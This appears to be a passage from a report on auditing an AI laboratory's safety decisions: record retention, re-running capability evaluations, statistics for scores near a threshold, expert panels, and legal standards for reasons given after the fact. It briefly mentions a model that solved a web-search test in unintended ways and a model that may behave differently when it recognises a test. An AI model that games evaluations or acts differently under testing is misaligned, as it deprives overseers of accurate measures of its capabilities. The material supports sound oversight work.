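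Timestamps can be wrong or altered. Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes to code, takes the date of a change from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can set it to anything. The time the company's server received the change is harder to fake. Copying a file may also give it a new date, so a report written in March can appear to date from June. When the order of two events matters, the auditor should look for a second record of each event in a system that different people control.

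Short retention periods are the most common problem and the easiest to prevent. On the first day, the auditor should ask the company to suspend automatic deletion and provide the history of its deletion settings. That history shows whether someone shortened the retention period just before or after the decision.

Google's deleted chats show how far a large company can let such records disappear. In Epic Games' lawsuit over Google's app store, the federal court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated its earlier finding, made after a hearing with witnesses and documents, that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant business chats. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in a separate case over its search business and, according to the ABA Journal, said he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". In 2025,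 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against the company over its advertising technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, she wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence, and its misuse of legal privilege, might well deserve sanctions.

Neither Judge Mehta nor Judge Brinkema sanctioned Google over its deleted chats, because each could decide the case on the evidence that remained. An auditor who learns that chats are gone should therefore keep looking, since emails, drafts and logs may be enough. But the surviving records may not be typical. If employees know that emails are kept and chats are deleted, they will probably make their franker remarks in chats, and the emails will make the discussion look tidier than it was. Google also had a legal duty to preserve evidence in these competition cases. What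 an auditor may infer from an AI laboratory's deleted chats depends partly on whether the laboratory had such a duty.

A company can also mislead an auditor, intentionally or not, through what it chooses to hand over. OpenAI's first set of transcripts shows how this can happen innocently. To guard against it, the auditor can check the files against a list from another source. For test runs, the auditor could draw 60 at random from the computing cluster's records, which usually belong to a different team, and look for each one in the evaluation logs. If 5% of all the runs were missing from those logs, a sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of including none of them. Finding all 60 is therefore good evidence that the logs are nearly complete. It can't rule out a single missing run, however, and one earlier run in which the model solved 22 tasks would be enough to change the finding.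 The auditor should therefore check every run of the model in question and use the sample for the rest.

None of these checks will stop a determined company from misleading the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, which differ in how much the auditor must rely on what the company supplies. Only the highest level would rule out significant deception, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

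### Traces and the reasons for a decision

Digital traces are strong evidence about consistency because they record the score, the limit and the time of approval. They also help with consideration, though they show more reliably that managers could have seen the results than that managers discussed them. They rarely provide evidence about reliance. In the 18-task case, every entry up to 15:40 would look the same if the managers had decided that morning to clear the model regardless of its score.

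There are exceptions. A manager may have written before the test that the launch would have to wait if the model reached 20. If software blocks access automatically above the limit, the code history can show that the block was active that day and that nobody could override it.

The re-grading at 18:00 also helps test whether the managers relied on the score, because it gave them a result over the limit. If they read the new score at 18:20 and closed access at 18:30, they probably took the limit seriously. If they left the model available and spent the next two days arguing that the three extra tasks shouldn't count, it is harder to believe that a score of 21 would have stopped them at 15:00. Neither reaction settles the question, because withdrawing a tool that colleagues are already using is harder than never providing it. But an auditor would learn more about reliance from the access switch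 and that evening's messages than from anything that happened before the call.

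## Re-running the evaluation and re-applying the criteria

An auditor can check an evaluation result by re-running the evaluation. Reading the log is not enough, because an entry recording that a model solved 18 tasks would look the same if the laboratory had run the test badly. Financial auditors call this kind of check re-performance. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies, defines it in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, as independently carrying out a procedure that the company's staff originally performed. Under the same standard, evidence auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

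At an AI company, re-performance can mean repeating the test, asking outside experts to apply the criteria to the original results, or working out from many past decisions which criteria the managers have been using. Researchers have measured how much AI test scores vary between runs, but the evidence on expert judgement and past decisions comes from medicine, the courts and psychology laboratories.

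A correct result does not show that anyone used the criteria, because the score of 18 would be correct even if the managers had never opened it.

### Repeating the test

The auditor needs the same checkpoint, the same 40 tasks, the same instructions and tools, the same limits on time and attempts, and the same grading program. (This assumes that the company still has the checkpoint and that the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.)

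It is best to start by re-grading the model's original answers, which the PCAOB standard calls recalculation, or checking the arithmetic. The answers are fixed, so the result should be exactly 18, unless the grader is an AI model whose verdicts vary. The auditor should run the model again only after re-grading. Otherwise, if the new score differs, the auditor won't know whether the model or the grading caused the difference.

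AI companies sometimes re-grade or re-run their own evaluations. In a list of corrections to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports finding more problems in a web-search test that the model had solved in unintended ways. For one set-up, staff marked three such answers wrong without running the problems again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For another, they removed the leaked answers and ran 11 problems again, and the model still solved eight. If they had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Because re-grading and re-running can produce different scores, the auditor should report which one they did.

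The auditor should also avoid improving the test, including its elicitation (the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do). With better tools the model might solve 26 tasks. That would be a good reason to call the laboratory's test weak, which bears on its adequacy, but it wouldn't make 18 the wrong score for the test the laboratory had promised to run.

### What chance can do near a limit

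Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Even with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes the model always produce the most probable continuation, small differences in how the hardware carries out and groups its calculations can change the course of a long task.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and the standard deviation between runs could exceed 1.5 points. For tasks of a similar kind, the standard deviation should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about five points on 40. Five points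 on 40 tasks is two tasks, which is the difference between the hypothetical laboratory's score of 18 and its limit of 20.

Results in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models, also fit this pattern. Across three runs of each model on each test, almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on a test with only 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

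The score of 18 is also an estimate of how often the model can solve tasks of this sort. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should contain the true rate 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual formula, which relies on the bell curve, fails on small AI tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every task, the usual interval shrinks to nothing, as though the model could never succeed. They recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which is

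(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 18 of 40 tasks solved, p is 0.45 and the calculation becomes

(0.45 + 0.048 ± 1.96 × √[0.00619 + 0.00060]) ÷ 1.096 = (0.498 ± 0.161) ÷ 1.096

The interval runs from about 31% to 60%, with the 50% limit well inside it. The Bayesian method, with an uninformative prior, gives about a 27% chance that the model's true rate is 50% or higher. Any score from 14 to 26 would leave 50% inside the Wilson interval. One run of 40 tasks is too small to separate a model slightly below the limit from one slightly above it. This uncertainty is a weakness in the criterion but does not mean the model breached it, because the framework bars models that solve 20 tasks and sets no limit on the true rate.

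### When the repeat gives 22

Suppose the auditor repeats the test and the model now crosses the limit by solving 22 tasks. This will probably alarm somebody at the company, but the result may not really have changed.

Both runs used the same tasks, so the auditor should compare them task by task. At least four tasks must have gone from failure to success. The evidence for a real change would be strongest if exactly four improved and none got worse. If each changed task was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). If six tasks improved and two got worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Even in the strongest case, the probability is above the usual 5% threshold, so the second run does not differ reliably from the first.

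However, two runs are weak evidence either way. The auditor can learn more from how many of the 40 tasks have unstable results. *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, describes five identical runs of one model on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16, but it had been deliberately chosen as unstable enough to reveal such variation. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, found much more stable results. Ten models repeated 28 tasks five times. Only 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task ever changed between pass and fail, and the average scores barely moved.

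An auditor would draw opposite conclusions about the score of 22 from these two patterns. If half of the laboratory's tasks were unstable, each with an even chance of success, a model that averaged 18 would solve 22 or more in about 6% of runs and reach the limit of 20 in about a quarter of them. If only eight tasks were unstable, close to the proportion in HEPToolBench, the model would solve 22 about once in 256 runs. In that second case, the auditor should suspect that something besides chance had changed, such as a tool or the checkpoint.

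Running the test five or ten times is therefore worthwhile. If half the tasks are unstable, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.7 tasks, so an average of 18 would be nearly three standard errors below the limit. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on their 500 tasks, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point improvement about 36.

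Counting repeated runs of the same tasks as independent evidence makes the confidence interval too narrow. Ten runs of 40 tasks give 400 attempts. If 180 succeed, applying Wilson's formula to all 400 gives an interval of 40.2% to 49.9%, which appears to just rule out the limit. But the model faced only 40 different tasks, and repeating them doesn't show how it would do on others. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning in language models, calculated intervals both ways. Those that allowed for the repetition were typically about four times as wide.

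The laboratory must also have decided what counts as solving a task. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% if one success in five attempts was enough, and 15.5% if it had to succeed all five times. Under a 50% limit, staff could use this agent unless the laboratory counted one success in five as solving the task. There is a good argument for counting it that way when the capability is dangerous, because a criminal can try again. But the auditor should use the rule in the laboratory's testing instructions at the time, and if there was no rule, should report that.

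Repeating the test checks the score behind the consistency claim. It doesn't replace that score, because the managers couldn't have relied on runs that hadn't happened yet. If ten repeats average 18 and range from 15 to 21, the recorded result is credible, and the decision remains consistent even though some repeats crossed the limit. If they average 27, the auditor should look for a cause. The laboratory may have tested another checkpoint, a tool may have failed, or someone may have run the test several times and kept the lowest score. Such selective reporting can be hard to detect from repeats alone. If half the tasks are unstable, a model that averages between 20 and 21 will typically score about 18 on the lowest of five runs. Logs of the earlier runs would be better evidence.

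### Giving the results to experts who don't know the decision

An auditor doesn't need an expert panel to check a result against a numerical threshold, such as whether 18 is less than 20. But some criteria require judgment. OpenAI's advisory group makes a "holistic judgment", and other frameworks use words such as "material". To re-perform such a decision, the auditor can give the original results to independent experts and ask them what the criteria required.

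The experts should receive the framework in force at the time, the testing instructions, and every result that the decision-makers could have had. They should not learn what the company decided or what the model did later. Fischhoff's students could not set aside an outcome once they knew it, and there is no reason to expect AI experts to do better. Each expert should work alone and write down a verdict and how they understood the criterion.

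It is hard to keep the experts from knowing what the company decided, because everyone in the field knows whether a famous model was released, and a distinctive set of scores may identify a model even without its name. The auditor can mix the real case with others, some from past decisions and some with altered results. At the end, the auditor can ask each expert to guess which model each file described and what the company had decided. Verdicts from experts who guessed correctly deserve less weight.

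The experts' interests also matter. The PCAOB requires auditors to assess the knowledge and skill of a specialist the company employs or hires, and any ties that would let the company influence the specialist's judgement. The same assessment suits a panel the auditor chooses, because many people who understand dangerous-capability tests have worked for an AI developer, own shares in one, or hope to be hired by one.

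The auditor then has to measure how far the experts agree. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead, since two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without thinking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts each judge the files for 20 models and agree on 16, or 80%. If each cleared 14 models, approving models at random at that rate would produce 58% agreement (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52, which is moderate agreement. If each had cleared 18, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so the same 80% would give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. With a larger panel, the auditor can average kappa over every pair of experts.

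Another reason to include extra files is that kappa cannot be calculated from a single case. Even unanimity on one case is weaker evidence than it appears, because five people tossing coins would all get the same result once in 16 attempts on average.

If the experts agree closely across the files, and nearly all of them would have barred a model that the company cleared, the decision was probably inconsistent with the criteria. If they disagree, the auditor should find out why before blaming them. Some disagreements are slips, such as overlooking a result, and disappear when the expert checks the file. Others come from the wording. In the 18-task case, for example, the experts could disagree about the two refused tasks if the testing instructions didn't say how to count refusals. The auditor can test this by giving everyone a rule for counting them and a second set of files. If the experts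 now agree, the company should add the rule to its instructions. If they still disagree, the decision depends on the judgment of whoever applies the criterion, and the auditor should report that more than one decision would have been consistent with it.

A separate panel of a few of the company's testers may also help, provided they had no part in the decision and don't know its outcome. If they agree with each other and the outsiders don't, the company probably has an unwritten rule. The auditor should then ask when staff adopted it.

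Studies in medicine suggest that auditors should expect some disagreement. In *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012) asked eight hospital doctors to judge the same 45 invented patients for suspected heart failure. The most junior and most senior doctors tended to use the information similarly. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, however, nurses assessing patients differed widely in how much weight they gave to the same signs. Experts on AI risk have far less agreed knowledge to draw on than clinicians, who work with signs that have established meanings, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

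A panel of experts tests only whether its conclusion is consistent with the managers'. The experts may reason carefully to the same conclusion that the managers reached because of the launch schedule.

### Inferring the criteria from many decisions

To learn about reliance, the auditor needs to know how decisions changed when the results changed. One decision cannot reveal this, but a series of them might. Psychologists call the method policy capturing. They record many decisions along with the factors that could have influenced each one, and find the set of weights that best predicts the decisions:

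y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄ + b₅x₅ + e

For the hypothetical laboratory, y would be 1 if the managers cleared a model and 0 if they didn't. The five factors could be whether the model solved 20 or more tasks, how many serious faults the testers reported, how many days remained before the planned launch, whether a competitor had just released a model, and whether the testing team recommended approval. Each b is the weight of one factor, b₀ is a constant, and e is whatever the factors don't explain. The computer chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often prefer logistic regression, which predicts the odds of approval. But if the managers never broke the limit, the best-fitting logistic weight for that limit is infinite.

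The auditor then compares the fitted weights with the stated ones. If the limit alone determined every decision, the simple equation would give it a weight of −1 and everything else a weight of zero. A substantial weight on the launch date would be evidence that the managers relied on something the framework doesn't mention. Each manager can also divide 100 points among the factors before seeing the results, so that the auditor can compare the fitted weights with that manager's own stated weights.

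Even with plenty of data, it can be hard to tell how much each factor mattered, because factors often move together. A laboratory's more capable models are probably also the ones it is most impatient to launch, and if so, no calculation can cleanly separate the effect of capability from that of impatience. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* reports that different measures of a factor's importance often disagree in this situation, and argues for using the raw weights, which show how much the decision changes when a factor changes by one unit.

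The equation also assumes that people add up all the factors, but they may use a shortcut instead. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, found that a simple rule predicted bail decisions in two courts better than a model based on due process. The judges were "passing the buck" by following the police, the prosecution and the previous court, whose own decisions had no significant relation to the facts of the case. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, did not find this advantage for the simple rule in 639 traffic-court files, so it may not hold for every kind of judge. For an AI company, Dhami's result is a good reason to include the testing team's recommendation among the factors. If managers always follow that recommendation, the auditor should examine how the testing team reaches it.

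An equation that closely fits past decisions may not reproduce the reasoning behind them. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a study of doctors, points out that such an equation can predict a doctor's judgements accurately without describing what the doctor was thinking.

### Eight decisions and five factors

A company may have made only eight comparable decisions. With five factors and a constant, the equation has six numbers to estimate, which leaves two degrees of freedom (8 − 5 − 1), or two independent pieces of information for checking how well it fits. With seven factors there would be none, and the equation would fit all eight decisions perfectly whatever the managers had done.

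Fitting five factors to eight decisions leaves only two degrees of freedom, so a good fit is weak evidence that the auditor has found the right factors. Researchers judge the fit by R², the share of the variation in decisions that the factors explain. If all five factors were pure noise, R² would still average about 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* reports the same average for Irish family doctors judging patients' risk of future disability from back pain, and 0.78 when they judged how severe the condition was at present. The lower figure for future risk is discouraging, since safety frameworks mostly concern harm that hasn't happened yet. With so few decisions, a weight must also be 4.3 times its standard error before the auditor can call it reliably different from zero, compared with about twice for fifty decisions.

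A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten decisions per factor. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model every 110 days, and at that rate a company would need about 15 years to make fifty decisions. The auditor could add smaller decisions, such as those on updates or staff use, but the framework may set different criteria for them. If the auditor chose only controversial decisions, the results could not be projected to the rest, because the PCAOB standard rules this out for specially selected items. And if the managers have cleared every model so far, y never changes, so the equation has no variation to explain.

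With so few decisions, the auditor should compare pairs instead of using the regression. For example, the auditor could ask why one model was cleared just before a launch while another with a similar score was held back when no launch was planned. If there are enough decisions for a regression, the decision it predicts worst is a good one to investigate. Either method can reveal a pattern but can't establish how any single decision was made, because managers who relied on the limit 49 times may have ignored it the fiftieth.

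### How well people know their own weights

If managers could accurately report what influenced them, the auditor could skip the statistics. Psychologists have studied this by comparing the weights fitted to people's decisions with the weights people claim to use. The claims were more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people mostly infer their own reasons would suggest.

The most thorough of these studies, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent. Each home had nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much each feature had counted. The correlation between these ratings and the fitted weights, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When people chose between films,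 it was 0.57. About half of those choosing homes had considered only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

People might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices. To check, Morris and colleagues paid other people to work out the weights from the same choices. These observers did worse, so the choosers must have known something that an outsider couldn't see. The result also surprised a group of 147 decision scientists, who had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

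People described their method less accurately, such as whether they had ignored minor features. Between 35% and 47% described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. No test of personality or ability, including a questionnaire about how well people thought they understood themselves, reliably identified the accurate ones. An auditor therefore has little reason to trust one manager's explanation over another's just because that manager seems more self-aware.

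Older studies were more pessimistic about self-insight, partly because they assumed that everyone weighs every factor. Only 40% of the people Morris and colleagues studied did so. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such research compares two reconstructions of a person's policy, one made by a statistician and one by the person. When the two differ, the statistician's may be wrong.

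Studies of whether experienced people know what drives their decisions give mixed results. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included other doctors'. They recognised the policies they had stated no better than those statisticians had derived from their decisions. In *Simply criminal*, however, most burglars correctly named the cue that best predicted their judgement of whether a house was occupied. Their answers matched the weights fitted to their judgements more closely when researchers asked an open question than when they asked for ratings. An auditor should likewise ask managers what mattered before handing them a list of factors.

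Managers are in a much worse position to explain their choices than the people choosing homes were. Morris and colleagues told participants from the start to notice how they were choosing, and questioned them immediately after 100 similar choices. A manager may have to explain one decision made months ago, and has a reason to prefer a particular answer. The study makes it more plausible that managers could know their reasons, but it doesn't make their word sufficient evidence.

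### Putting invented cases to the managers

The auditor can partly remedy the shortage of real decisions by adding hypothetical ones. The auditor writes 60 short descriptions of imaginary models and asks each manager separately which ones they would clear. With five factors, that leaves 54 degrees of freedom for each manager. The auditor can also vary the factors independently, so that high scores no longer coincide with urgent launches.

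The most informative cases are near the limit. One case might describe a model that solved 21 tasks, with a launch planned for next quarter. Twenty cases later, the same model appears with different wording and a launch planned for tomorrow. If a manager bars the first and clears the second, the launch date made the difference. The interview question "What score would have stopped you?" also presents an invented case, but its purpose is obvious. A manager judging 60 cases that differ in five ways will find it harder to work out which answers look good.

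Invented cases may not closely resemble real ones. The nurses judged patients both on paper and in a clinical simulator, and mostly over- or undervalued the same signs in each, although they weighted heart rate more appropriately in the simulator. This is encouraging, but a simulator still differs from a real ward. *On getting inside the judge's mind (2017)* criticises research on judges for using unsuitable methods, and recommends cases that represent the ones judges really meet. The auditor should therefore base the imaginary models on real test reports and avoid combinations that would never occur. Making the factors more independent can make the cases less realistic, so the auditor will have to accept some correlation between factors and some loss of realism.

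Other differences are harder to remove. The managers made the original decision together on a call, and people who are strict alone may be lenient in a group, so the auditor could give them a second set of cases to decide jointly. They are also answering later, perhaps after rereading the framework because of the audit, and the launches are invented, so no customers are waiting for them.

Invented cases therefore test reliance only indirectly, by showing how managers respond to the criteria today. They also provide stronger evidence that a manager ignored the limit than that the manager followed it. If a manager clears models that solved 21 or 22 tasks whenever a launch is close, even knowing that an auditor is watching, it is hard to believe that the manager would have kept to the limit in the original decision. A manager who bars all of these models knows the rule, but may not have followed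 it when a real launch was at stake.

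## Weighing the evidence and wording the audit conclusion

An auditor of the 18-task case may now have two managers' accounts of the call, a log of who opened the results, and a repeated test. None of these settles whether the managers applied their criteria, but the auditor still has to write a conclusion. Financial auditors and US courts have rules about what to accept when a record is missing. Those rules were written with accountants, highway officials and litigants in mind, so they apply to an AI company's safety decisions only by analogy.

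### What auditing standards accept

The strictest rule applies to auditors' own work. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, requires auditors to record what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. If a gap in the file later raises doubt about whether they did the work, paragraph .09 requires them to prove they did it with "persuasive other evidence". An oral explanation alone is not enough, though it may clarify other written evidence. For example, an auditor can't prove she checked a contract just by saying so, but if she finds an old email with a question about it, she may explain what the question meant.

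PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) explains in an appendix that the board had considered a harsher rule, adapted from California law, which would have presumed that undocumented work had not been done unless the auditor could show otherwise. Some commenters feared that courts outside California would treat this as a rule of evidence. Others argued that nobody could rebut the presumption in practice if oral explanations didn't count. The board dropped the presumption but still required other evidence.

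Missing minutes are weaker evidence against an AI laboratory's managers than a missing working paper is against an auditor. Auditors have an unconditional duty to document their work and know that an inspector may read the file, while managers may have no such duty. The limit on oral explanations applies more readily to managers because, like auditors, they can misremember and have an interest in the answer.

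The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's internal controls over financial reporting, is closer to the AI auditor's task. Paragraph .51 allows for controls that leave no documents. In a smaller company with less formal paperwork, an auditor may combine inquiry with other procedures, such as observing the work, inspecting informal documents or re-performing the control. Paragraph .50 ranks these methods by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

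This ranking needs adjusting for a single past decision, which the auditor can no longer observe. The standard ranks re-performance highest, but a hurried chat message could be better evidence that the managers considered the score than a perfect re-run. The standard also allows a control to fail occasionally and still count as effective, but if a framework requires managers to review the results of every model, one skipped review is a breach.

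### Why a sign-off proves little

Suppose all four managers at the hypothetical laboratory ticked "results reviewed" on an approval form five minutes before staff got access. They could have ticked the box without reading the results. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a management review works.

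The alert recommends looking at what the reviewer did. In its example, a company has four branches, and each branch's controller compares monthly expenses with the previous year's figures and the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a set amount and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. To test this review, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis, and checks whether the controller found the same differences. The auditor also sits in on some of the discussions or reads summaries of them, and finds out what anyone did as a result.

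An AI auditor can do much the same with a page of test results. The auditor marks what a careful reader should have questioned, such as two refusals or five tasks that never ran, then looks for signs that a manager asked about them. The tick becomes believable if a manager wrote to a tester about the refusals before the call, but it is very weak evidence if nobody asked why five tasks failed to run.

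The Center for Audit Quality, a US organisation of audit firms, repeated the warning about sign-offs in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013). It also reminded auditors not to accept weak evidence because they believe management is honest, or settle for whatever supporting evidence is easiest to get. This is good advice for auditing a friendly laboratory, where the easiest evidence to get is usually a manager's assurance.

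### How courts treat decisions without reasons

In April 1968, the US Secretary of Transportation agreed to a plan for a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. Federal law allowed him to fund a road through a park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. He gave no reasons for thinking the project met these conditions. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government submitted sworn statements, prepared for the lawsuit, that he had made the decision himself and that it was supportable, and two lower courts accepted the statements.

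The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) overturned those rulings. The Court held that the law did not require the Secretary to issue formal findings, so their absence did not by itself invalidate his decision. But it rejected the sworn statements as "post hoc" rationalisations and ordered the trial court to review the full record that the Secretary had before him when he decided. If that record didn't show what he had considered, the trial court could make the officials involved testify.

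Courts usually avoid questioning officials about their thinking. If officials recorded findings when they decided, a court needs strong signs of bad faith before it can question them. The Court reasoned that without such findings, questioning the decision-makers might be the only effective form of review. The Secretary could write formal findings instead, but the trial court would have to view them critically because he would be writing them after the decision.

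An auditor can follow the same order of preference: documents from the time of the decision, then testimony from the people who made it, then any explanation the company writes after someone challenges it. If the hypothetical laboratory offers a memo about the decision after receiving the auditor's letter, the auditor can accept it as the laboratory's present account, but not as a substitute for minutes. The PCAOB's documentation standard has a useful rule that late additions to a file must carry the date, the name of the person who prepared them and the reason for adding them.

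A later case shows how a court can test an explanation against other evidence. In March 2018, the US Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court majority compared that reason with a record that included over 12,000 pages of internal material. The Secretary had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Staff first approached two offices that had no role in enforcing the act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General, and the department then declined to discuss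 other ways of getting better data. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and upheld an order sending the decision back to the Secretary's department.

Under the Court's ruling, officials may take office with a preference, look for support for it, and have reasons they don't mention. A court cannot reject a stated reason merely because there were others. Similarly, an auditor should not dismiss a manager's explanation that the model scored below the limit just because the manager also wanted an early launch. The auditor would need further evidence, such as a message from before the test asking a colleague to find a clause that would let the launch go ahead. Even that message would count only against reliance, not against consistency. The Court likewise did not hold that the citizenship question itself was unlawful.

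Three justices thought the evidence was too thin even in this case. In an opinion by Clarence Thomas, they warned that political opponents can easily accuse officials of hiding their motives. Auditors will seldom have 12,000 pages of internal discussion, so they should be slow to call a reason contrived.

Auditing a private company differs from judicial review of a government agency in several ways. US courts limit the questioning of officials partly because it intrudes on another branch of government. That limit doesn't apply to an auditor, who can question managers from the first day without first finding signs of bad faith. Courts also start by presuming that officials acted properly, whereas an auditor has no reason to presume that a company followed its framework, or that it didn't. Agencies have to disclose the grounds for their decisions so that courts can review them, but a company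 owes an explanation only if a law, a contract or its own framework requires one. A judge can also compel testimony and send a decision back to the agency, while an auditor can only report that a manager refused to answer.

### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

These rules help an auditor rank the evidence but don't show how much several weak pieces are worth together. A likelihood ratio can help. It compares how probable a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

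likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is useless. For the claim that the managers discussed the score before clearing the model, an auditor might make these estimates:

| Evidence | Probability if they discussed it | Probability if they didn't | Likelihood ratio |
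|---|---|---|---|
| A manager says they discussed it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| A manager says they didn't | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| A log shows that a manager opened the results shortly before the call | 75% | 25% | 3 |

The numbers are illustrative. The research on memory gives reasons to keep the ratio for interviews low, but no figure for managers at AI companies.

To combine the evidence, the auditor starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by each ratio. With even odds, two managers who recall a discussion, and the log entry, the result is

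1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6.75 ÷ 7.75, or about 87%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the discussion happened, the first manager's answer doesn't help predict the second's. If the second manager is only repeating what the first said, the second account adds no evidence, so its ratio is 1 and the odds are 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. If there is an even chance that the second manager is only repeating the first, the second ratio is about 1.19 (0.95 ÷ 0.80) and the probability is 84%.

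Those differences are small because the log entry provides most of the evidence. Without it, dependence between the managers' accounts matters much more. Four managers who independently recall a discussion would raise the probability from 50% to 84%, but four managers repeating one person's story would raise it only to 60%. Interviews and traces can also depend on each other, because a manager who reread the log before the interview may be repeating the log.

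An admission can outweigh several assurances. If one of the two managers says they never discussed the score, the probability falls from 87% to 53%, because a manager is much less likely to say this if it isn't true. Similarly, under PCAOB guidance on internal controls, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is.

The probability also depends on the auditor's starting odds. If the managers had discussed the score for only one in five earlier models, the starting odds would be 1 to 4, and the same three pieces of evidence would give a probability of 63%. If they had discussed it for four in five, the probability would be 96%. The ratios are also uncertain. With even starting odds, ratios of 1.2 for each interview and 2 for the log would give 74%, while ratios of 2 and 5 would give 95%.

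Because the result varies so much, the auditor should not print "87%" in the report, where readers would take it for a measurement. The calculation is more useful for finding which evidence the conclusion depends on. Without the log entry, the two independent interviews would leave the probability at 69%, so the auditor should spend time checking who really opened the page.

Each claim needs a separate calculation. Managers who would have cleared the model at any score could still have opened the results and talked about them, so all three ratios may be close to 1 for the reliance claim. The same evidence that makes it 87% likely that managers considered the results might make it not much more than 50% likely that they relied on them.

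### When silence counts against the company

Missing records also have a likelihood ratio. Suppose that when this laboratory's managers discuss a score, 19 discussions in 20 leave some trace, such as a message or a slide. The auditor searches thoroughly and finds nothing. That would happen 5% of the time if the managers had discussed the score and, to keep the example simple, always if they hadn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.05, so if the auditor began with even odds that the managers had discussed the score, the probability that they did is now about 5%.

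The same lack of records would mean little in a laboratory where only one discussion in ten leaves a record, because the ratio would be 0.9 and the probability 47%. If discussions usually leave a record but half of those records have since disappeared, the ratio is about 0.53 and the probability 34%. A lack of records is therefore strong evidence against a company only if its staff would normally have left a record, the record would have survived, and the auditor searched where it should have been. The auditor can estimate how often staff leave a record by looking at other decisions for which a recorded call proves that managers discussed the results, and counting how many of those calls also left messages.

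Two justices in the Overton Park case read the same thin record differently. Hugo Black found no sign in it that the Secretary had "raised even a finger" to obey the law, and wanted to send the matter straight back to him. Harry Blackmun, who joined the majority, pointed out that the project had run for more than a decade under several officials, and that Congress had changed the law partway through. An AI company that adopted its framework a month before a decision might also have a sparse file for an innocent reason.

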